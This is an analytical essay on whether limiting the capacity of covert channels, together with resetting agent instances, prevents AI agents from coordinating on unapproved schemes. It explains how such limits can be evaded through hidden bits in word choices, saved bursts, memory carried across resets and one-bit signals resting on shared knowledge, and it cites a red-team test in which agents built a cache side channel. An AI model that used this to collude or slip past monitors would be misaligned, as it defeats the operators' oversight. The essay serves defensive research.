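# Whether rate-limiting covert channels between AI agents prevents coordination or only slows it

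## The two claims and the quantities they turn on

A covert channel is a route that passes information between parts of a computer system in a way its designers didn't intend or its rules forbid. Computer scientists have studied such channels since the 1970s. They matter for AI because companies now run language models as *agents*, programs that work through a task in many steps by writing code, calling tools and reading the results, and often run many copies of one model side by side. An operator may want to isolate those copies from each other, for example when one checks another's work or two serve rival customers. Even after the operator removes obvious links such as a chat or a common folder, the copies can usually still affect what the others see, because they may share a processor, a cache, a job queue or a human reader.

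Suppose some of these agents would carry out a joint plan their operators had not approved (a *scheme*) if they could agree on one. An operator who cannot close the remaining covert channels can usually limit how fast they carry information, but people disagree about whether this can prevent a scheme. Some think it only delays the scheme, since a slow message still arrives. Others think an operator who also resets and replaces the agents often enough can prevent it altogether, because no agent lasts long enough to receive the whole message.

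### Lampson's bill

The usual starting point is *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which Butler Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program from writing files or sending messages does not prevent this, because the owner has to receive a bill, and the program can hide data in the exact amount. If any price from $100.00 to $110.23 would look plausible, the program can use the price to send any one of 1,024 messages. Lampson thought that a restricted form of bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

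The leak through the bill can be closed by having the customer work out the amount from published prices and allowing the service only to accept or refuse the job, much as firms do with purchase orders. Other leaks are harder to close. A program that alternates between heavy and light use of the machine sends a signal to any other program that can observe how fast the machine runs. To stop that, the operating system would have to make the program's load follow a pattern the customer had fixed in advance, by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Lampson warned that this might take a lot of resources, and suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could use fewer by limiting the channel's capacity instead. Any measure that lowers a channel's capacity without removing the channel is a *rate limit*.

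Lampson used "covert" more narrowly than most people now do. He reserved it for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine, and classed the bill as a legitimate channel that the service misuses. Schroeder de Witt (2026), retelling the same story in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, calls the bill a covert channel. The wider sense suits AI agents better, since the messages they are allowed to send often have the most room for hidden information.

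### Bits, capacity and lifetimes

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, so Lampson's bill carries ten bits. The *capacity* of a channel, written C, is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Bits per hour are a convenient unit for slow channels. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that at any rate below capacity, a sender can make errors as rare as desired by spreading the message over a long enough run of signals.

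Even a very weak influence therefore has a capacity. Say that one agent can make a shared machine slightly busier or slightly idler each second, and that a second agent's reading of the load matches the intended signal 51 per cent of the time, where pure guesswork would match 50. If the errors are independent from one second to the next, the capacity per reading is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = 0.51,

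which comes to about 0.00029 bits. Over the 3,600 readings in an hour that makes roughly one bit.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model. All instances of a model share the same *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, but each has its own working memory, which holds what it has read, written and concluded during its job. An instance's *lifetime*, L, is the time from its start to its reset or end. A *reset* returns the working memory to an earlier or empty state. *Rotation* ends the instance and gives its work to a new one. Neither operation by itself affects files, logs or messages that the instance left elsewhere.

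Operators also use monitors, which can be people or programs, to read their agents' logs. The *monitoring window* is the stretch of activity that a monitor examines together before deciding whether something is wrong. A monitor that judges each hour of logs separately has a one-hour window, even if it has been running for months.

The remaining quantity is the scheme's *requirement*, B, which is the number of bits that must pass between the agents before the scheme can succeed. B is small if the agents already know what to do and need only a signal to begin, and much larger if one has to send the other a password or a piece of software.

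### Two claims with one fraction in common

The delay claim says that the scheme succeeds after a time

t = B / C.

If a scheme needs a 64-bit message, which is eight characters of ordinary computer text, a channel of one bit per hour delivers it in 64 hours, a little under three days. Halving the capacity doubles the wait to five days and eight hours, and cutting it to a hundredth of a bit per hour makes the wait about nine months. The wait is finite at any capacity above zero, so on this view a rate limit only delays the message.

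The prevention claim says that the scheme fails whenever

C × L < B.

If the channel and the scheme stay the same but the operator ends both instances every eight hours, each pair can pass at most eight bits in its lifetime. The scheme needs 64. In practice, fewer than eight bits would be available for the scheme, because two new instances must first find each other and agree on a code. The number of bits this takes is the *set-up overhead*, S. If S is five, three bits per lifetime remain.

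Dividing both sides of the inequality by C gives L < B / C. The prevention claim relies on the same arithmetic as the delay claim, but treats the result as a deadline, so that every instance must end before the message could be complete. The two sides disagree about what happens after the reset at hour eight. If the second pair of instances starts from nothing, the count goes back to zero and the scheme is no nearer to finishing after a year than it was after the first shift. If the eight bits survive in a file or a half-finished piece of work, and the next pair can find them and carry on, then the eighth pair finishes the message at hour 64, as if no reset had happened. The bits of a scheme's progress that survive a reset are its *carry-over*, M.

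### Where the claims come from

Lampson's note contains early forms of both claims. He observed that, with a suitable code, a program can send information reliably over the machine-load channel through any nonzero effect on the machine, though the rate might be very low. This is the delay claim without the division that gives the length of the delay. Directly after that example, he wrote that a confined program "must be memoryless", meaning that it must keep nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise the service could collect the customer's data and wait for its owner to call. He thought this rule would be easy to enforce, and he asked for it in addition to closing or bounding the channels. He did not suggest that forgetting could make up for a channel left open.

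The closest work in AI safety to the prevention claim concerns *oracles*, AI systems that can act on the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it earns its highest reward by escaping confinement, and at least one possible answer would lead its human readers to release it. In one of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, the designers estimate K, the size of the smallest message that could do harm, and permit only answers shorter than K. In the extreme case, the oracle may answer only yes or no. K is the same quantity as the requirement B, and the cap applies to a whole answer, so the design doesn't involve a rate.

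Armstrong and O'Rourke also call the design "episodic", meaning that the oracle must optimize only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also optimized later rewards could give a series of answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. The low-bandwidth design does not require wiping the oracle's memory between questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use termination when they consider several oracles at once. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe if someone can check the first half by itself and the designers run the first oracle, reward it, and terminate it before running the second. If nobody can judge the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply one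 part of a dangerous ten-bit message, and both benefit when the reader puts the parts together. In the safe procedure, the human reader still has the first five bits after the first oracle is terminated. The protection comes from incentives, because the first oracle has already collected its reward and gains nothing from an escape that the second might complete. An operator who rotates agents without settling their incentives in this way does not get that protection.

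K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at the same Oxford institute as Armstrong, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion among highly capable question-answering systems is fragile and that designers can readily avoid it. He says collusion is harder when there are many participants, when even one defection would ruin the plan, when the systems differ in history and objectives, when they make one-off decisions that the others mostly cannot observe, and when they lack common knowledge about their situation. He writes that it is natural to apply "fixed (hence memory-free)" systems to many problems, which yields "history-blind, single-move decisions", and he presents this as a by-product of ordinary engineering practice. He also assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system, which is much of what is in dispute when channels are covert.

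The 2019 list has no limit on communication. Drexler had added one by 2022, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of the argument, keeps the requirement that information flow only through limited causal channels. Drexler had earlier described the systems as memory-free, but the essay describes them as fixed models applied to a series of problems, "in effect" history-blind. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent for a system that answers one question and stops. They differ for an agent that reads a project folder when it starts work, since a model with fixed weights can still pick up notes from its predecessor. Copies of a single model also lack one of Drexler's safeguards, because his list counts similarity among the participants as a condition that helps collusion.

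Capping message size and using instances that cannot see history together suggest that C × L < B. But neither Armstrong and O'Rourke nor Drexler multiplies a rate by a lifetime or bounds how much information many short-lived agents could pass along in sequence.

### What each claim has to assume

The delay claim requires little knowledge of the numbers. C must be above zero, B must be finite, progress must accumulate, and nobody must intervene before t has passed. The prevention claim requires an upper bound on C, a lower bound on B, and a reset that leaves no usable carry-over. An error in either bound can invalidate it. With eight-hour lifetimes and a 64-bit scheme, an operator who believes the capacity is one bit per hour when it is really ten has allowed 80 bits through, so the inequality fails because 80 exceeds the 64 bits the scheme needs.

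**That C can be known.** Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and each channel the operator misses adds to the total. Language models make the problem worse because nobody can work out their behaviour from a specification. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) follows older security work in treating a claim about a covert channel as a claim about capacity, which needs a number. It gets that number by running a set of adversarial encoders against a monitor and measuring how much data still gets through. The result covers only those encoders, and a better one might get more through.

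*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts the capacity for hidden content in plain-language messages between agents at several bits per *token*, the word or piece of a word in which models read and write. At three bits per token, 64 bits fit into 22 tokens, about one sentence. A real pair of agents may achieve much less than this capacity, which is far above one bit per hour. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol meant to remove this capacity. The protocol reduces each message to a compressed form of the permitted task information, then turns that into text by a fixed rule, using public random numbers, so that the sender cannot choose the wording. A verifier rejects any message that does not conform. The protocol aims to bound how much the accepted messages, with their timing and tool calls, reveal about a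 hidden plan to someone who already knows the permitted information.

**One assumption is that B is fixed and not tiny.** Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that designers unsure of K may have to set the cap far lower than they would like. Schroeder de Witt goes further and doubts that reducing capacity bounds harm at all, since capable agents with enough shared background may need only a single bit. If B is one, an eight-hour lifetime at one bit per hour is too long to prevent coordination. The delay claim also loses most of its interest, because the delay is only an hour.

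The prevention claim depends on the agents losing what they learned when L ends. Whether they do depends on what the operator wipes. In the experiments in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), clearing both agents' whole memory stopped collusion in every model tested, but removing only one part of it usually did not.

**The value of a delay depends on someone noticing the slow use in time.** A 64-hour wait is useful if a monitor spots the signal at hour 20 and the operator shuts both instances down, but it does little if nobody is looking. The prevention claim doesn't need a monitor if its inequality holds, but an operator who has overlooked a channel or a log file will find out only by monitoring. A rate limit also makes hidden messages harder to detect. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) extends to AI agents the standard result that hidden messages are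 revealed by the difference between innocent and coordinated behaviour, which the parties can shrink only by sending less. Agents held to one bit per hour are already sending very little, and a monitor with a one-hour window would see only about one bit of the 64-bit message at a time.

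## How a limit on rate relates to the total that gets through

Both claims depend on knowing C and on the assumption that a low C means little information gets through. That assumption can fail because a rate that seems tiny per second adds up over a working day. In some channels, the long-run rate is also a poor guide to how much passes in the first few minutes.

### What the US government counted as slow

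The best-known official limits on covert channels come from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book, first published in 1983 and made a standard in December 1985. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets out how fast a leak must be to count as serious on computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

The guideline classes a covert channel's rate as "high" above 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a system that leaks data as fast as an ordinary device prints can hardly be called secure. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, because some slow channels are so deeply built into a system that removing them would cost too much. The guideline also recommends that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that might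 exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators can detect and deal with significant leaks.

The table converts these rates into totals and adds the rate at which a 64-bit message takes exactly one eight-hour lifetime.

| Rate | Bits in eight hours | Bits in a day | Time to send 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2,880,000 | 8,640,000 | 0.64 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 28,800 | 86,400 | 64 seconds |
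| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 2,880 | 8,640 | 10 minutes 40 seconds |
| 8 bits per hour | 64 | 192 | 8 hours |

The guideline accepts a channel of 1 bit per second in most settings. Such a channel leaks 86,400 bits a day, which is 10,800 characters of text, or roughly 1,800 English words. At that rate, a ten-megabyte database would take about two and a half years to leak, but a 56-bit key for DES, the standard US cipher of the period, would take less than a minute.

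So the thresholds make sense only if harm grows with the volume of the leak and losing a few dozen bits is tolerable. Someone trying to stop a 64-bit scheme can't assume that. With eight-hour lifetimes, they have to keep C below 8 bits per hour. The guideline's acceptable rate is 450 times higher than that, and even its auditing threshold is 45 times higher.

### What a lower rate costs

The guideline does not demand a lower rate because, for many channels, the techniques that reduce the rate below a certain point also slow the system for its legitimate users. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, express this trade-off in formulas, using the example of a database that keeps copies of a record at several levels of secrecy.

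When a user at the lowest level wants to change the record, users at all levels vote, and the change goes through only if nobody votes no. A hostile program at a higher level can send a 1 to the low user by voting no and a 0 by voting yes. Other voters sometimes vote no for their own reasons, which turns some zeros into ones. The operator can add to this noise by making everyone vote no at random with probability p, but then honest changes fail more often.

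With 15 voters, an honest change needs 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average. The table lists this number alongside the capacity left to the hostile program, calculated with the standard formula for a channel in which only the zeros are noisy.

| Chance p of a random no | Average attempts per honest change | Capacity, bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.147 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 0.030 |
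| 0.3 | 211 | 0.0052 |

Cutting the capacity by a factor of about 200 makes honest users wait about 200 times as long. At one attempt per second, the last row still leaves the hostile program nearly 19 bits per hour, more than twice what the 64-bit example allows.

The tradeoff with performance isn't always this bad. Moskowitz and Kang also describe a device called the pump, which sits between a low-secrecy sender and a high-secrecy receiver. It stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay based on how quickly the receiver has been responding lately. This gives the receiver much less control over when the sender hears back, and it reduces performance only slightly if the two sides work at about the same speed. But a pump protects only the known route it was built for.

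### Why capacity can mislead

Suppose the operator has accepted the drawbacks of lowering C, and C is in fact low. If the channel behaves the same way every time the agents use it, C × L is a safe ceiling on the total that gets through, because n uses can never convey more than n times the capacity of one use. This ceiling may not hold for channels that change over time.

Capacity is a long-run average. For a channel without errors, Shannon defined it as the logarithm of the number of different messages that fit into a time t, measured in bits and divided by t, as t grows without limit. What happens early on therefore does not affect the result.

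Moskowitz and Kang make the point with a channel that carries its first bit in one tick of the clock, its second in two ticks, its third in four, and its nth in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Every bit arrives without error. The first n bits take

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks,

so the average rate is n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. That is 0.27 after four bits and less than 0.01 after ten, and it tends to zero. The capacity is therefore zero, yet the channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks.

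If a tick is one second, 16 bits get through in the first day and only 24 in the first year. A 64-bit message would take about 585 billion years. The delay formula t = B / C fails here for messages of any length, because C is zero and the formula implies that even a 4-bit message never arrives. The protection depends almost entirely on the message length, B. There is practically none against a 4-bit scheme, but a 64-bit scheme would take far too long to work even if the operator never reset anything.

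Rotation can make such a channel leak more. If each new pair of instances starts again at one tick per bit, an operator who replaces the pair every 15 ticks lets 4 bits leak each time. The channel had a capacity of zero without rotation, but it now leaks at a steady rate of 0.27 bits per tick. Whether those bits accumulate depends on the carry-over, M, but rotation makes more of them available. The paper's second example is a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but every restart that revives it releases another 100 bits.

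Ordinary software rate limits often have this shape. Many of them let a user save up unused allowance and spend it in a burst. A limit that averages one bit per hour but allows 60 saved bits would let an instance that starts with a full allowance send 68 bits in eight hours, enough for the 64-bit message. The operator needs to put the burst into the sum:

total in a lifetime ≤ burst + C × L.

### Length, time and fidelity

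Moskowitz and Kang propose supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion". The system's owner specifies a tolerable leak with three numbers: the length of the message in bits, the time it takes, and the fidelity with which it arrives, as a percentage. The owner can tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive. For a 10-bit message, the owner has to decide whether it matters if the leak takes a second or a week, and how garbled the message can get before it stops being dangerous.

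The prevention claim already includes two of these numbers, length as B and time as L. It would hold in the zero-capacity example if it were restated as: a scheme fails if the channel cannot deliver B bits *within any one lifetime*, whatever the channel's long-run average. The claim omits fidelity, which can change the answer in either direction.

A partial message can still help the agents. If B is 10 and only 8 bits arrive, the receiver can guess the other two and will be right one time in four. If a wrong guess has no consequences, the receiver can try all four possibilities. If only 8 bits out of 64 arrive, the chance of guessing the rest is one in 2⁵⁶, which is negligible. To prevent coordination, C × L therefore has to be well below B, and the margin needed depends on how many wrong guesses the agents can make.

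Fidelity can also work against the agents, because a short message sent over a weak, steady channel takes longer than B / C to arrive reliably. The earlier machine-load channel, with readings that are right 51 per cent of the time, reaches its one bit per hour only if the sender spreads a long message over very many readings. An agent sending a single bit can do no better than repeat it and let the receiver go with the majority. After an hour, or 3,600 readings, the majority is right about 88 per cent of the time. Getting to 99 per cent takes about three and three-quarter hours.

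### Leaks that grow more and more slowly

If an operator could force a channel to slow down the way the zero-capacity channel does, the total leak would stay small for a very long time. In 2010 Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed a method called predictive mitigation that does something close to this for timing channels, which leak secrets through the times at which a program produces output.

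In a simple version, a gate between the program and the outside world releases results on an announced schedule, say one every q seconds. If a result is ready early, the gate holds it until its slot. As long as the program keeps up, an observer can predict every release and so learns nothing from the timing. If a result isn't ready for its slot, the observer learns something from the gap, and the gate doubles the interval between later slots. A program can therefore signal through its timing only by missing slots, and each miss makes the next signal slower.

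The bound comes from two counts. Let the gate run for a time T, and let m = T / q be the number of slots at the original speed. Even if the program misses as often as it can, the misses come after q, 3q, 7q and 15q seconds and so on, so there can be at most log₂(m + 1) of them. Each miss falls in one of at most m slots or doesn't happen at all, which makes m + 1 possibilities and so at most log₂(m + 1) bits. The timing can therefore leak no more than

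(log₂(m + 1))² bits.

With one-second slots, the bound is about 269 bits in the first day and 620 in the first year, compared with 86,400 and 31.5 million for a steady channel of one bit per second. The first-day total is still more than a 64-bit scheme needs. Ten-minute slots lower the bound to 31.5 bits over an eight-hour lifetime, well below 64, but then every result may have to wait up to ten minutes even when nobody is misbehaving.

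The yearly bound depends on whether the gate keeps its schedule when the operator replaces the instance. If it does, the bound with ten-minute slots is about 246 bits for a whole year. If the gate goes back to ten minutes for each new instance, every eight-hour shift has a new limit of 31.5 bits, so the ceiling again grows linearly with time and reaches about 34,500 bits over the year. The drawback of keeping the schedule is that five misses stretch the interval to five hours and twenty minutes, and the next instance inherits that interval even if it behaves well.

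An operator who wants the total to grow slowly over many agent lifetimes should therefore reset the agents but not the gate. The method covers only the timing of results that pass through the gate, not their contents or any route around the gate.

### Whether anyone can state C for AI agents

These calculations all assume that somebody has identified the channel. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) puts identification first. The analyst then works out the highest rate each channel can reach, deals with the channel under a stated policy, and produces evidence of having done so. The guide describes the aim as finding the illicit routes, "(hopefully all)" of them. That caveat is important because one missed channel can be faster than all the others together.

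The guide says that looking for covert channels is pointless in a system where users decide who may see their data, because a hostile program acting for a user can give the data away through ordinary, permitted requests. Similarly, an operator of AI agents gains little from limiting a processor channel to one bit per hour if the agents can also write each other free text, where a single sentence may have room for 64 hidden bits.

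The operator also has to decide which flows are forbidden before anyone can count the channels. The National Computer Security Center compares a policy that forbids two parties to communicate at all with one that permits messages in only one direction. Routes that the second policy permits can be covert channels under the first. An agent that reviews another's code has to read that code, so information must flow from the worker to the reviewer. If the operator wants nothing to flow back, the reviewer's verdict and even the time at which it finishes are channels.

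The most direct attempt to put a ceiling on what AI agents can hide in their messages is *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, whose verifier accepts only messages that follow from the permitted information by fixed rules. Its main theorem concerns the information that the accepted messages reveal about a hidden plan, given everything the agents were allowed to say. In outline,

total leak ≤ leak through the compressed content + declared leak through everything else,

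with both terms summed over all the turns of the conversation. "Everything else" covers timing, tool calls, wording and actions in the environment, so far as the verifier has not closed them off. The theorem assumes that the declared figures for these remaining channels are high enough. It can add up a set of estimates correctly, but it can't tell the operator whether the estimates are right. If someone puts the timing leak at 0.01 bits per turn and it is really 1 bit, the certified total is wrong by a factor of up to a hundred.

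A second theorem gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity. If the rules leave an agent M equally acceptable things to say and the agent can choose freely among them, the choice can carry log₂ M bits. A planning agent with eight reasonable next steps can hide 3 bits in each decision and 64 bits in 22 decisions, however tightly the verifier controls spelling and format. The protocol can use its public random numbers to make the choice instead, which removes the channel but also some of the judgement the operator wanted from the agent.

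The experiments in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* are consistent with this. They measure how much more accurately a decoder guesses the hidden state than it would by always guessing the most likely one. In synthetic tests under the strictest settings, the decoder had no advantage, and the estimated leak was at most 0.0636 bits. In tests with small open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage was about 2 percentage points for summarizing and about 35 for planning and negotiation, where the agents have more acceptable choices. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might find codes that they missed.

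Forcing messages into a fixed format was enough to bring the decoder's average advantage down to zero in that test, so the case for the full protocol's more demanding proofs rests more on the theorem and the possibility of cleverer attackers than on this result. Logging messages without rejecting any left the advantage at 31.5 percentage points, the same as with no defence. An audit of the kind called for in the Orange Book may help administrators respond to a leak, but only after the bits have got through.

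Even with a low bound per message, the total that gets through can be large if there are enough messages. With a full proof for every message, the protocol took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn, so about 1,046 consecutive turns fit in eight hours. If every turn leaked 0.0636 bits, the total would be about 67 bits, just over the 64 that the scheme needs. Proving only one turn in six makes the protocol much faster, but it also allows many more turns in the same eight hours.

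The guarantee also applies only within the protocol. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* excludes physical side channels, a compromised verifier, and universal claims about untested kinds of work. OpenAI reported a leak through a physical side channel in October 2026, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Test agents on separate virtual machines exchanged data through the hardware they shared. Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* that the agents had been asked to do this. A verifier that checked every word those agents wrote would not have affected that route.

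Testing alone can't fill the gap, because a red team that gets 5 bits per hour through a channel has shown only that C is *at least* 5. An upper bound requires an argument about the channel itself, such as how often its state can change or how many signals a receiver could tell apart. Such arguments still hold as the models improve.

For some routes, an operator can show that the total number of bits carried has a ceiling, and then add the ceilings together. Suppose the messages can carry a lifetime total of at most 5 bits and the timing of results at most 31.5. Together they can carry at most 36.5 bits, so a scheme that needs to send 64 bits through them will fail. If the agents also share a processor that nobody has analysed, the operator has no upper bound on what passes between them.

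## Schemes that need only one short message

An operator who can show that at most 36.5 bits pass between two agents over their lifetime has ruled out a scheme that needs 64 bits, but not one that needs a single bit. Such small schemes are the strongest argument for the view that rate limits only delay coordination.

### Small secrets and steady leaks

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) divides secure systems into two kinds. A *fixed-source* system is compromised once a small, fixed amount of information has leaked, while a *continuous-source* system is compromised only if information leaks at a high enough rate.

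*Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016) gives an encryption key as a typical fixed source. If nobody changes a 128-bit key, leaking it over a year is as bad as leaking it in a second. A company that regularly files patents is closer to a continuous source. Its secrets become public when it files, so a slow leak delivers each one too late to be useful.

Carrara recommends reducing the channel's capacity only for continuous-source systems. For fixed-source systems, Carrara recommends auditing, which means looking for signs that someone is using the channel. The relevant measure is how much information can pass before a watcher probably notices. This advice is supported by the fact that a lower rate only postpones the loss of a secret that stays valuable.

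Some schemes between AI agents require them to keep exchanging information, and these resemble continuous sources. Others require only a very small, fixed amount, as when one agent only has to tell another "now".

### How one bit can be enough

Schroeder de Witt gives the most developed argument that schemes needing only one short message are a realistic worry. He uses Lampson's example of a customer who can't stop a program from hiding data in its bill but can limit how much each bill carries. That limit, multiplied by the number of bills, is the most the program's owner can learn. Schroeder de Witt accepts that this limits the information leaked but denies that it also limits the harm.

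His argument starts with the program and its owner sharing a good deal of knowledge about the world. If both can reason, this knowledge gives them *Schelling points*, options that stand out enough for both to pick the same one without discussing it. Suppose both know that leaking one particular yes-or-no fact about the customer would cause most of the harm. The program can then send only the answer, without identifying the question, which in the extreme case takes one bit.

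Suppose a customer's record is one megabyte, or 8 million bits, and the limit lets one bit through. A program that leaks one bit by accident might give away part of a postcode, but one that works out what its owner wants to know can use that bit to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

The same reasoning applies to joint action, since a short signal can select a plan as easily as it can reveal a fact. If two agents would both come up with the same 1,024 plans and list them in the same order, ten bits are enough to pick one. If only one plan stands out, a single bit can say whether to start. In general the requirement is

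B = H(X | K),

where X is what the receiver needs to know to play its part, K is what both agents already know, and H(X | K) is the average number of bits it takes to specify X to someone who knows K. A rate limit lowers C but leaves K untouched.

One objection is that this is just data compression, and that the theory of covert channels has always allowed the parties to use any code they like. Schroeder de Witt partly agrees, but says the sender's choice of what to keep according to the harm it will do is new. The reply is fair, though it makes the claim more modest than it first appears. Every theorem about capacity still holds, but designers often wrongly add the assumption that a small leak is harmless.

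There is some evidence that one language model can help another considerably with a very short message. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt a problem and then ask a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Only the answers need to be sent, ten bits in all, because the stronger model can work out the questions by simulating the small one. Of the problems that only stronger models had solved at first, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. For a competition mathematics problem, a full written answer from the stronger model would have taken about 18,000 bits.

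However, the ten bits explain only part of the small model's success. Rinberg and colleagues also let the small model answer its own questions, so it received no outside information. The table gives the share of these problems it solved this way.

| Benchmark | Small model answers its own questions | Stronger model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% |
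| Short Python programs | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 10.8% | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the small model thinking again, even though the stronger model could see the correct answers when it replied. So the ten bits gave the small model little knowledge it lacked. But in a scheme that needs only a go signal, the receiver doesn't have to learn anything from the message.

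The evidence on coordination itself is less direct. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settle on the same conventions in coordination games, and preliminary work suggesting that separate agents do this reliably only if they have shared materials, repeated contact or common knowledge. These results make the individual steps of his argument plausible, but they don't demonstrate agents using one bit to carry out a plan against their operator.

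### Three ways to restore the guarantee

According to Schroeder de Witt, limiting leakage does limit harm if the operator can establish any of the following: the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the shared resources to settle on the same harmful question, or the remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey the fact.

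An operator can sometimes ensure that the sender is not strategic by making it an ordinary program. A job scheduler that follows a fixed rule does not pick out the most damaging fact to send in a spare bit, and the operator can confirm this by reading its code. Operators can't check a language model this way, and they want it for the same abilities that make it strategic, such as planning and predicting what others will do. The condition is therefore useful for deciding which parts of a system need to be models, but it is little help with the parts that do.

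Denying agents a shared question is hardest when they are copies of one model, because they have the same training and tend to find the same things obvious. Models from different companies differ more, though they have learned from much of the same public text. An operator can still withhold local knowledge, such as what the other agent is working on, what access it has or whether it exists. Without that knowledge, an agent will find it harder to guess which question a bit answers. The preliminary work on shared materials and repeated contact suggests that this would help, though how much is unknown. Schroeder de Witt says it is unclear what tools could control what agents treat as common knowledge.

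The condition on capacity is the only one that a rate limit can meet, and it is very demanding when the harmful fact is small. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit. If the fact is true of only one customer in a hundred, its entropy is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Keeping the leak below the fact's entropy also doesn't make it harmless. If only 0.1 bits about an evenly balanced fact leak in a lifetime, the receiver can still guess it correctly up to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a blind guess. To keep the receiver below 55 per cent, the operator must limit the total to about 0.007 bits. Over an eight-hour lifetime, that is a capacity of 0.0009 bits per hour, about 1,100 times lower than the one bit per hour in the running example. Even the much smaller cuts in capacity in Moskowitz and Kang's voting database slowed honest users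 severely.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that for small, damaging facts this condition amounts to removing the channel. When the harm is spread over many bits, he says, ordinary capacity reduction often works and the classical reasoning still holds.

### What this means for an agent's lifetime

A channel limited to one bit per hour can carry a one-bit go signal in an hour. The limit would therefore prevent this coordination only if every instance ended within the hour, but many agents now work on tasks that would take a person a day or more.

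Even much shorter lifetimes would not stop the signal completely. Over the machine-load channel, a receiver that is right about 88 per cent of the time after an hour is still right about 80 per cent of the time after half an hour and 69 per cent after ten minutes. When C × L < B, a message can't arrive *reliably*. This protects well against long messages, because the receiver has to get every part right, but a scheme that needs only one bit may work with a decent guess.

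How much the errors matter depends on the scheme. If a false start would expose both agents, 69 per cent is poor odds and they may prefer to wait for a better signal. They can act on a weak signal if a false start would look like an ordinary mistake. Operators can make errors riskier for the agents by investigating failed attempts instead of putting them down to chance.

### Stealing a terabyte

Stealing a model's weights is at the other extreme, because the file is so large that the limit on speed becomes a serious obstacle. A one-terabyte file (10¹² bytes) takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to send at one megabyte per second. The table compares this file with shorter messages over the slow channel from the running example.

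| What has to pass | Requirement B | Time at 1 bit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A go signal | 1 bit | 1 hour |
| A choice among 1,024 known plans | 10 bits | 10 hours |
| A random 128-bit key | 128 bits | 5 days 8 hours |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion bits | over 900 million years |

Model weights don't fit neatly into either of Carrara and Adams's classes. A thief needs a fixed amount of data, as with a key, but the amount is so large that lowering the rate can help a great deal.

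Most secrets that defenders care about, such as emails or source code, are small compared with the normal traffic leaving a data centre, but model weights may not be. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed using this difference to protect weights. If the servers that run a model can send out less data in total than the weights contain, an attacker who fully controls those servers still can't get the whole file out over the network.

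Greenblatt illustrated this with an imagined future model whose compressed weights take up 10¹⁴ bytes. If that model wrote a short book for every person on Earth, it would produce about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. With very optimistic compression, to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. Greenblatt gave such limits about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to resort to physical attacks, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. A later update to the proposal is less optimistic, because companies had started to favour smaller models, which are quicker to steal.

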